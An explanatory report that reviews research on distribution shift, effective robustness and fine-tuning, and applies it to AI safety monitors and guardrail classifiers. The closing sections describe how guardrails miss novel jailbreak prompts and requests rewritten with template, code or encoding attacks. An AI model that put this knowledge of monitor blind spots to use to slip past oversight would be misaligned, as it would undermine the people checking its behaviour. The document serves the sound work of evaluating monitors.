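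Even where a line fits well, some models must fall off it. Suppose a two-class classifier on the simulated line has accuracies of 95% ID and 87.5% OOD. Replacing half its answers with coin flips lowers these to 72.5% and 68.8%, but the line predicts 66.2% OOD at the new ID accuracy. The coin flips therefore add 2.5 points of effective robustness while making the classifier less accurate on both distributions. Miller and colleagues use this kind of example to explain why their conjecture cannot cover every possible model.

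### When ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions

ID accuracy is uninformative about OOD accuracy when the two are weakly correlated, and misleading when they are negatively correlated. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that negative correlations are more common than earlier studies suggested.

The usual cause is a spurious feature, one that improves predictions on familiar data but worsens them on unfamiliar data. Suppose most of the harmful prompts in a monitor's training set ask the model to play a role, and few of the harmless ones do. Relying on role-play will raise the monitor's ID accuracy but lower its accuracy on traffic in which novelists use role-play and attackers use other methods. For the simple case of linear regression, Teney and colleagues prove that adding a spurious feature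 always reduces the ID error, and increases the OOD error if the feature's behaviour changes enough between the two sets.

Their main experiment used Camelyon17 again. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting points, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten networks, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy, and their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell.

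Earlier researchers could easily have missed this trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one graph, the downward trends disappeared and left a vertical band. The common practice of discarding models with less than the best ID accuracy has a similar effect because it removes the models needed to see a trade-off.

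They found negative correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. One was Civil Comments, a collection of public comments labelled as toxic or not. Its OOD score was accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments, such as toxic comments that mention a particular religion. When they fine-tuned a small language model, ID and OOD accuracy usually peaked at different points in training. Linear classifiers trained on the frozen model's activations resemble the probes used as safety monitors, and with these the trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy was minimal. This is mildly encouraging for probes, but the model was tiny and the comments came from a single source.

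Miller and colleagues never claimed that every shift produces a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, and they presented Camelyon17 as an exception themselves. Some of the newer counterexamples are also small. In a set of yearbook portraits from different decades, the correlation was mostly positive, with a slight trade-off among the most accurate models. Teney and colleagues reply that those are the models people choose between, and this seems right for monitors. If the trend reverses near the top, a line that holds overall from 60% to 99% is of little help for choosing between monitors at 98% and 99%.

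They also say that the prevalence of negative correlations is hard to estimate. Such trade-offs can sometimes be avoided. On Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task beat all of their models on both ID and OOD performance.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data can also reverse the correlation. In one experiment, they fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region, using correct labels for some networks and labels corrupted with a probability of 0.5 for others. Among networks that fitted their training data perfectly, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated with correct labels and negatively correlated with corrupted ones. Among networks that did not fully memorise the corrupted labels, the correlation was positive but weaker.

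To memorise a wrong label, a model must find something distinctive about that case, so it usually gives weight to irrelevant features. This does little damage while those features behave as they did in training, but when a shift changes them, the many small weights can add up to a wrong answer. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers that meet certain conditions, the lower bound on OOD error rises with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses.

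More training data can widen the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. In a synthetic linear experiment, ID accuracy rose with the size of the training set whether or not there was label noise, but OOD accuracy fell when there was noise, because a larger set contained more wrong labels to memorise. This matters for guardrail classifiers because developers often use language models to label the training data, and those labels can be wrong. However, the experiment's 50% corruption rate is far higher than a careful developer would accept, and a monitor that makes only a few passes through a large training set may never memorise its errors.

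The satellite images came from FMoW, one of the datasets on which Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Changing the training data was enough to reverse the correlation. The relationship therefore depends on the training data, the shift and the group of models, so a monitor trained on new data may not follow a line that its developer fitted to older monitors.

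### How a benchmark can hide the problem

A positive correlation may also mean that a benchmark doesn't test what it is supposed to. If a spurious feature remains helpful in the OOD set, a model that depends on it will do well on both sets. The points will lie on a line, and readers won't be able to tell from the graph that the model depends on the spurious feature.

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses several groups of these images, including two in which colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time, and a third in which it disagrees 90% of the time. A classifier that used only colour would score 90%, 80% and 10% on them. Someone who trained it on the first group and tested it only on the second would see a modest drop and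 might call it robust. Standard training methods did keep high accuracy on the first two groups but had poor accuracy on the third.

More varied data narrowed the gap between worst-case and median accuracy. Adding a group in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time left worst-case accuracy far below the median, but adding one in which colour disagreed with the label 80% of the time brought the two much closer. The equivalent for a monitor would be to include harmless prompts that look like attacks and attacks that look like ordinary requests. Adding another thousand typical harmless prompts and another thousand typical attacks might change very little.

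Averaging can hide a failure even when the test set does contain the difficult cases. Suppose that a familiar cue misleads the monitor in 20% of OOD cases, and consider three monitors that rely on it more and more:

| Monitor | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy where the cue is harmless | OOD accuracy where it misleads | Overall OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 80% | 60% | 76.0% |
| B | 90% | 87% | 45% | 78.6% |
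| C | 95% | 93% | 30% | 80.4% |

Overall OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, as the line predicts. But accuracy falls by half on cases where the cue misleads, which are the cases an attacker would look for. This is a good reason to report accuracy separately for each type of attack.

The image results stand despite these criticisms. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 test whether accuracy carries over to freshly collected images, and it does so predictably. They provide less evidence about what happens when someone removes the cues a model has learned to use.

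### Question answering, inference and other text tasks

Early evidence from text was much like the evidence from images. Miller and colleagues recount that researchers built new test sets for SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark based on Wikipedia, and found that scores on them correlated almost perfectly with scores on the original. The new sets closely followed the procedure used to build the original, which probably made the shift mild.

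Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, chose harder shifts. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. To obtain models with a wide range of ID scores, they varied model size, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of parameters they adjusted. They then plotted OOD scores against ID scores and found several different shapes:

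| Task | Typical relation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | Rising straight lines, with a shallower one for the smallest model |
| Finding names in text | Rising straight line |
| Question answering | Rising slowly, then steeply |
| Inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | Falling, then rising |
| Toxic comments | Rising on two test sets, falling on the adversarial one |

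Yuan and colleagues plotted raw scores instead of probits, and removed outliers by hand to make the fits clearer. The choice of axes could account for some of the shapes they found. On SQuAD, their fine-tuned model scored 93.1, compared with 51.2 on a set of adversarial questions. A probit line of slope 1 through that point predicts an OOD score of about 7 when the ID score is 50, 27 when it is 80, and 51 when it is 93. On ordinary axes, this line becomes a curve that rises slowly at first and then steeply, much like the question-answering results. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and the real task later. That may be true, but the bend alone is weak evidence for it.

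A probit line cannot fit a fall followed by a rise, and the cause of this V shape may differ between test sets. On one adversarial inference set, all the scores were between about 28% and 38%, and random guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. Much of the V shape on that set may therefore reflect small differences between models that could barely do the task. Yuan and colleagues attribute the pattern to a shortcut, such as counting the words that two sentences share. In their account, mid-sized or partly trained models learn the shortcut, and only better models learn to ignore it.

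Other studies support the idea that inference models depend on shortcuts. Teney and colleagues review a study in which copies of one language model that differed only in their random seeds scored similarly on a standard inference benchmark but very differently on a set designed to defeat shortcuts. Another study in the same review found negative correlations on three inference benchmarks and a positive one on question answering, where the shifts were milder.

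### Toxic comments

The toxicity task in BOSS is the closest of these benchmarks to safety monitoring. Its language models are old, but the largest one that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned has 3 billion parameters, which is within the range of recent guardrail classifiers. Training used 60,000 comments from Civil Comments, and the three OOD sets were:

- Implicit Hate, 21,480 tweets, including hateful ones without obvious slurs
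- ToxiGen, 940 machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them subtly toxic
- AdvCivil, 823 comments altered with typos and distracting sentences to fool a classifier, then checked by people.

Yuan and colleagues chose test sets because they caused large drops. A fine-tuned T5-large model scored 87.2% on Civil Comments, 68.8% on ToxiGen, 63.8% on Implicit Hate and 57.5% on AdvCivil. It scored 85.0% on a set of offensive tweets and 80.4% on posts from a white supremacist forum, two datasets left out of the benchmark. The model's distribution-shift gap, measured from its Civil Comments score, thus ranged from 2 to 30 points depending on the test set.

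On Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy on Civil Comments, but more slowly, so weak models did better on these sets than on Civil Comments and strong models did worse. On AdvCivil, the results formed two separate lines, and OOD accuracy fell along both as ID accuracy rose. Yuan and colleagues argue that better ID accuracy came partly from spurious cues, which the adversarial changes removed.

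Their results for individual models suggest a simpler possibility. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Civil Comments (ID) | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, instructions only | 10.6 | 80.9 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| T5-3B, instructions only | 21.0 | 75.9 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, instructions only | 67.7 | 43.7 | 57.3 | 60.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples in the prompt | 89.7 | 20.2 | 63.6 | 59.7 |
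| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 86.3 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 70.6 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 87.2 | 57.5 | 63.8 | 68.8 |
| Small reference model, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 50.7 | 62.3 | 65.7 |

On every test set, the scores of T0-3B and of LLaMA-7B with examples add up to between 100 and 104. We would see this if T0-3B labeled nearly every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B labeled nearly every comment benign. If so, about 90% of the Civil Comments test set is benign and about 80% of AdvCivil is toxic, while the other two sets are somewhat more benign than toxic.

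A model with no ability to recognise toxicity could then produce all three trends. As it shifted from always answering "toxic" to always answering "benign", its accuracy would rise from about 10% to 90% on Civil Comments and fall from about 80% to 20% on AdvCivil. On Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, its accuracy would rise gently and cross the line of equal accuracy. The plots include models from the very start of training, and some of these may have been doing little more than giving the same answer to every input.

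The fine-tuned models have clearly learned something. A model that matched T5-large's ID accuracy by only mixing the two constant answers would score about 22% on AdvCivil and 59% on ToxiGen, far below T5-large's actual scores. On Implicit Hate, though, it would score about 63%, only one percentage point below T5-large.

Even among the fine-tuned models in the table, AdvCivil accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, except for an ensemble that scored only 83.0% on Civil Comments and 47.0% on AdvCivil. A model trained with FreeLB, a method that adds small adversarial changes to the model's inputs, scored 85.6% on Civil Comments and 63.6% on AdvCivil. The small reference model's ID accuracy is 3.0 points higher than that, but its AdvCivil accuracy is 12.9 points lower.

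A stricter threshold could produce almost exactly this pattern. Suppose that, on both test sets, a model correctly passes 5 percentage points more of the benign comments but misses 17 points more of the toxic ones. With the class shares estimated above, its accuracy would rise by 2.8 points on Civil Comments and fall by 12.6 on AdvCivil. Spurious cues may well contribute too. But the falling line here does not prove that better toxicity detectors are easier to fool, nor do the rising lines prove that better detectors generalise.

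The same uncertainty affects the comparison between fine-tuned classifiers and general-purpose language models. With instructions alone, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 80.6% on AdvCivil, 23 points more than the fine-tuned T5-large. But it scored 11 points lower than T5-large on both Civil Comments and Implicit Hate, where most comments seem to be benign, so it may have flagged more comments of every kind. Yuan and colleagues add that it may have seen some of these public datasets in training. Separate scores for toxic and benign comments would show how much the threshold matters.

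## Have larger models and more data raised effective robustness on those benchmarks?

Scaling has raised effective robustness on these benchmarks mainly when it also changed the kind of training data. Adding more examples from the same source, and training larger models on them, raised accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data together, along the baseline trend. Training on much larger and more varied datasets sometimes raised accuracy on unfamiliar data above that trend, but fine-tuning then removed some or all of the advantage. Most guardrail classifiers are fine-tuned language models, so they could lose this advantage in the same way.

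### More images, more classes and larger networks

In the broadest early test, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 2020. These included 86 designed to be robust and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set.

To isolate the effect of quantity, they trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images. Models trained on more data were more accurate but had no more effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Cutting the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 or 125 did not change effective robustness either. Both experiments only shrank ImageNet, so they could not detect a benefit that appears only in much larger datasets.

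Better architectures didn't help beyond what their higher ImageNet accuracy predicted. Most methods designed for robustness didn't either, at least on newly collected photographs. Resistance to artificial changes poorly predicted resistance to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions, and at −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes.

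Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had extra training data:

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | Google's JFT collection, 300 million images | +1.1 |
| ResNet101 | The same JFT collection | −0.23 |

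The gains are small for so much data. The line predicted that the EfficientNet would lose 8.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. It lost 7.5, so it closed about an eighth of the gap. The ResNet101 used the same collection of images and closed none of it. The two models differ in architecture and training method, so it is hard to say why only one benefited.

Some gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The best model with extra data had 29.1 points of effective robustness there, but one adversarially trained model without extra data had 22.7, and combining two methods for altering training images gave 11.2. An intervention that does little for one shift can therefore do a lot for another.

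Some test sets can also make scale appear to improve effective robustness. ImageNet-A contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while stronger models gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet. The stronger models would therefore be far above a line fitted to the weaker ones. A jailbreak benchmark made of prompts that got past an earlier monitor could produce the same jump.

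### CLIP and the dispute over its cause

The first large and consistent gains came from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. It has one network that converts an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training with a contrastive loss makes each image's list more similar to its own caption's list than to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and chooses the one whose list is most similar to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the benchmark's labelled examples.

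*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so this result alone does not establish the cause.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, captions in training, captions at test time, and the contrastive loss. They concluded that the source of the images was the main cause.

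To test the effect of captions, they recovered from Flickr the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found that CLIP models trained on these captioned ImageNet images were not robust, while those trained on six other collections were.

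Fang and colleagues then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness almost without language. They trained a network on only the images from YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned photographs, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

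The evidence did not support the remaining explanations either. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness. Some changes to the test captions raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

The argument is weakest on the number of images. Fang and colleagues ruled this out as the cause of CLIP's robustness by citing experiments that trained on random subsets of existing datasets, none of which approached 400 million images. However, the experiments with captions are good evidence that language supervision is not what makes CLIP robust.

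Shi and colleagues questioned whether the gain was effective robustness or came from an ID test set that did not match the models' training data. They trained CLIP models on 15 million images from LAION, another web collection, and compared them with ImageNet classifiers. With ImageNet as the only ID test set, the LAION models had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points. When the prediction also used accuracy on a LAION test set, the average fell to zero. For models trained on YFCC, it fell from 2.6 points to 0.8.

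The second ID test made OOD accuracy far more predictable. In the comparison with LAION models, the fit explained 98% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, up from 22%. The method also worked fairly well on downloaded CLIP models not used in the fitting. Those trained on LAION appeared to have 22.6 points of effective robustness when measured with the ImageNet test alone, but 1.3 points with both tests.

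Both groups of researchers attribute CLIP's advantage to its training data and differ mainly over what to call the advantage. Under either name, CLIP's higher accuracy helps a developer who needs to classify sketches. But as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, CLIP's training images may overlap with the OOD test sets. Its results are therefore weak evidence that broad training helps with something new, such as an attack invented after training ended.

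In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP had effective robustness on naturally occurring shifts but generally did no better than standard models on the benchmark's other tests.

### How fine-tuning removes the advantage

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before using it for a specific task. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pretrained image models, effective robustness rose and then declined. On ImageNet-V2 it had vanished by the end of fine-tuning, although some remained on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions. Models that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

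Effective robustness can fall even as OOD accuracy rises. On the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10, an ID accuracy of 92% corresponds to 82.6% on the newer CIFAR-10.1 test set, and 98% corresponds to 94.1%. Suppose a model scores 92% ID and 85.6% OOD partway through fine-tuning, then 98% ID and 94.1% OOD at the end. Its effective robustness drops from 3 points to zero, while its OOD accuracy rises by 8.5 points. In Andreassen and colleagues' experiments, too, both accuracies could rise while effective robustness fell.

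Larger networks reached higher peaks, as did networks pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. The benefit of more pretraining images eventually levelled off, possibly because the number of training steps stayed the same. Fine-tuning on harder examples also raised the peak, but left the model with lower final accuracy.

At its peak, one of these models correctly classified about a tenth of the ImageNet images that every standard model got wrong. This suggests that pretraining had given it abilities that ordinary ImageNet training does not produce.

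A model can evidently lose effective robustness during fine-tuning even if it remembers most of its original task. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but preserved no more effective robustness. Reusing the original class labels and changing the order of easy and hard examples also failed to help.

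### Averaging the weights

A simple remedy worked better. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. If *w*₀ is the list of weights before and *w*₁ the list after, the new model has the weights

*w* = (1 − *α*)*w*₀ + *αw*₁.

The mixing coefficient *α* runs from 0, the original model, to 1, the fine-tuned one. They recommend 0.5 when there is no other basis for choosing. The result is a single network of the same size, so running it takes no more compute. The table gives the percent accuracy of a large CLIP model, with accuracy under distribution shift averaged over five test sets.

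| Version of the model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet and lowered it by almost 5 on the shifted sets, so OOD accuracy fell along with effective robustness. CLIP could already do the task before fine-tuning, so it had more accuracy to lose than a model that starts with an untrained output layer. Averaging the models from before and after fine-tuning recovered the loss and beat both of them on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. On six other shifts, averaging raised OOD accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

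When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was usually more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model more confident on ImageNet, so each had more influence where it was more accurate. Averaging every layer is harder to explain, because the average of two networks trained from different random weights usually performs no better than chance. It probably works here because the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the zero-shot model and fine-tuning did not change its weights too much.

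Shi and colleagues included this method in their stricter comparison. Averaged versions of CLIP models pretrained on LAION had 4.7 points of effective robustness with both ID tests, down from 8.3 with ImageNet alone. This was one of the larger gains that remained, though the researchers doubt that their evaluation method can properly define the training distribution of an averaged model.

The same experiments show that choosing among fine-tuned versions by ID accuracy is risky. Two learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step, gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

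Lighter fine-tuning does not always preserve more robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting image models to one style of image, testing each on other styles. Training only a final linear layer gave the lowest OOD accuracy, 61% on average, while full fine-tuning gave the highest, 73%. These figures are accuracies rather than distances from a baseline line, so they do not measure effective robustness directly. The results probably differ from Wortsman and colleagues' because CLIP's existing features already suited their task. If the frozen features do not separate the classes well, a linear layer trained on them will perform poorly on any data.

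### Language models

For question answering, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* covers more than 350 language models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The ID test was SQuAD, and the OOD score was an average over 15 other datasets. Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness. Models that answered from instructions alone, or from a few examples in the prompt, were well above the line for fully fine-tuned models.

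Despite that advantage, models given examples in their prompts were not the better choice. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher than the best prompted model on SQuAD and about the same on the other datasets. Fine-tuning added ID accuracy that did not carry over to OOD data, but it did not lower the best OOD score.

The amount of fine-tuning data seemed to matter more than the number of weights that changed. Models trained with methods such as LoRA, which train only a small set of added weights, were no more robust than fully fine-tuned models. But GPT models fine-tuned on 1,024 examples had lower effective robustness than those fine-tuned on 16. Models fine-tuned on a few examples also kept more effective robustness when they wrote out the answer than when they used a new output layer to mark it in the passage. Many guardrail classifiers write their verdict as text,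 so they may also keep more effective robustness.

Size may help in some of these cases. After fine-tuning on a few examples, GPT models with over a billion parameters were more robust than smaller models, although the smaller ones also had different architectures. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with search results, most prompted models lost their advantage, but two of the larger ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B, kept it.

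More recent work suggests that pretraining data still matters more than size. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed over 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from several families of language model. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. For two datasets *x* and *y*, the losses followed a curve of the form

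*L*ᵧ ≈ *K*(*L*ₓ − *E*ₓ)^κ + *E*ᵧ,

where *E*ₓ and *E*ᵧ are the lowest losses that the models could reach on each dataset, and *K* and κ set the shape of the curve. It serves the same purpose as the baseline line. If a change in training improves generalisation, the new models should lie on a lower curve, with less loss on *y* for the same loss on *x*.

Changing the pretraining text moved models onto a clearly different curve. Even removing duplicates from one dataset moved the curve slightly. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect on the curve. Replacing Llama's architecture with the very different Mamba also had little effect.

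These results extend the image findings to modern architectures, but the setting differs from that of safety monitors. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on general text and standard benchmarks before any fine-tuning, and the models they trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters. Weight averaging has also been used on language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used it on mathematics problems to combine the varied answers of early fine-tuning checkpoints with the higher accuracy of later ones, but did not test whether it helps under distribution shift.

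### Predictions for monitors

If monitors follow the same pattern, variety in the labelled training data should matter more than volume. Ten times as many prompts from the same generator should improve both ID and OOD accuracy without adding effective robustness. Prompts from new sources, in new languages or with new kinds of attack are more likely to add it, probably on shifts that resemble the new prompts.

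The case for variety is weaker for pretraining data. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of pretraining images was the main influence on effective robustness after fine-tuning. Using a quarter as many ImageNet classes, with four times as many images in each, made no difference. The main test used iWildCam wildlife photographs, which come from a very different source than ImageNet's images.

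This fits with the earlier experiments if more data helps only when it comes from a different source than the fine-tuning data. Training on larger random subsets of ImageNet does not raise effective robustness on ImageNet's own variants, but more ImageNet pretraining can help a wildlife classifier. For a guardrail classifier, more general text in pretraining might therefore raise effective robustness even if more labelled prompts do not. Larger language models are often pretrained on more text, so when a large classifier lies above the line, the cause may be the extra text instead of the model's size.

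Light adaptation may also preserve robustness that heavy fine-tuning loses. An LLM judge that works from instructions alone should have more effective robustness than a classifier fine-tuned on many thousands of examples, though not necessarily higher OOD accuracy. Averaging a classifier's weights with those of its starting model might keep some of the starting model's robustness and some of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, if the starting model can already label prompts when asked.

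The robustness of probes is harder to predict because they leave the monitored model's weights unchanged but still learn from a narrow set of labelled examples. In Andreassen and colleagues' comparison, zero-shot CLIP had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP with a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet had none, so fitting even one layer to in-distribution data can be enough to remove the advantage.

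## Do guardrail classifiers that score well on public benchmarks catch unfamiliar attacks?

Guardrail classifiers that score well on public benchmarks do not reliably catch unfamiliar attacks. Guardrails with excellent scores on published prompts have missed most of the attacks in some new test sets, though in others the public score predicted performance well. The size of the drop also depends on how researchers built the test, and the most striking result needs some correction.

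### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guardrails with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 prompts. Public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary conversations supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. About half of those 145 placed a harmful request in a respectable setting, such as corporate security testing or academic research.

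Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guardrail overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Even the best guardrail caught only a quarter of the prompts with a business setting. Young concludes that guardrails should be judged mainly on generalisation rather than overall accuracy.

However, about 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. A guardrail that passed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 31 points with no change in its behaviour. (The sources that Young lists add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445. The extra 100 are in the harmless column, and the published accuracies fit the smaller total.)

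Young also reports accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which allows an estimate of recall on each set. The estimates below assume that each guardrail passed the ten harmless new prompts at the same rate as harmless prompts in general. If that is wrong, recall on the new attacks could be up to 7 points higher or 3 points lower than estimated. All figures are percentages. Young gives separate results for only nine of the ten guardrails.

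| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new | Harmless prompts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 | 9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 85 | 38 | 8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 44 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 49 | 23 | 6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 49 | 19 | 10 |
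| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 59 | 50 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 33 | 25 | 4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 48 | 34 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 | 3 |

The mix of harmful and benign prompts accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap, since the model missed about four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. The mix explains none of Qwen3Guard's gap, which is slightly larger when measured by recall.

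Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices against new attacks because their gaps are so small. But both models also misjudged about a third of the harmless prompts, so their small gaps may only mean that they were close to guessing. In 11% of its responses, the Granite model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

Some of the new prompts may not be attacks by the standards of the guardrails' developers. Young's examples include a bereaved customer asking for a refund after the deadline and a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A guardrail trained to detect dangerous content could reasonably allow both. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but Young defined what to refuse, and each developer may define it differently.

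### Contamination and familiar sources

Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. In one case where developers checked for such overlap, it made little difference to the scores. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) searched the training data of their own 0.6-billion-parameter guardrail for copies of its test prompts. They found matches for 21% of the prompts in the Aegis-2.0 benchmark, but the F1 score stayed at 0.823 when they removed the exact copies. On a large set of jailbreaks, recall fell from 80.6% to 78.4% when they removed the one attack type whose templates appeared in the training data.

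Their search could not detect translated or disguised copies, and other guardrails may have memorised more. Still, contamination would have to inflate benchmark scores far more than this to explain a drop of about 60 points.

A test can overstate a classifier's performance even when no test prompts were copied into the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used 18 datasets to train probes that detect malicious prompts. Cross-validation, which tests on prompts held back from the same datasets, gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than testing on a dataset left out of training. A classifier using the same kind of activations could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. A monitor can therefore do well on familiar sources partly by recognising where a prompt came from.

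### Is there a line in Young's results?

Young did not fit a line to these accuracies, so we calculated the correlation ourselves. Across the nine guardrails, the correlation between accuracy on public and new prompts is 0.21, or 0.22 on the probit scale (R² about 0.05), with a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.8. We found no linear relationship, but nine guardrails are too few to rule one out.

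Using the recall estimates instead of accuracy raises the correlation to about 0.45 (interval −0.3 to 0.9). Much of the remaining scatter comes from the two guardrails that misjudged a third of the harmless prompts. Omitting them gives a correlation of 0.78 on the probit scale (interval about 0.1 to 0.97), but this is probably too high because they were chosen for omission after the results were known.

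Even if those seven guardrails do follow a line, a guardrail that catches 90% of public attacks would be expected to catch only about 37% of the new ones, compared with about 25% for a guardrail that catches 50% of public attacks. Improving a guardrail's public score would therefore add little protection against prompts like Young's.

### The same requests in a different form

A cleaner test changes only the form of the harmful requests. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 100 harmful prompts from the Aegis dataset using three types of attack. LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of the originals, but only 50% after a template-based attack, 20% after a code-based one and 12% after an encoding attack.

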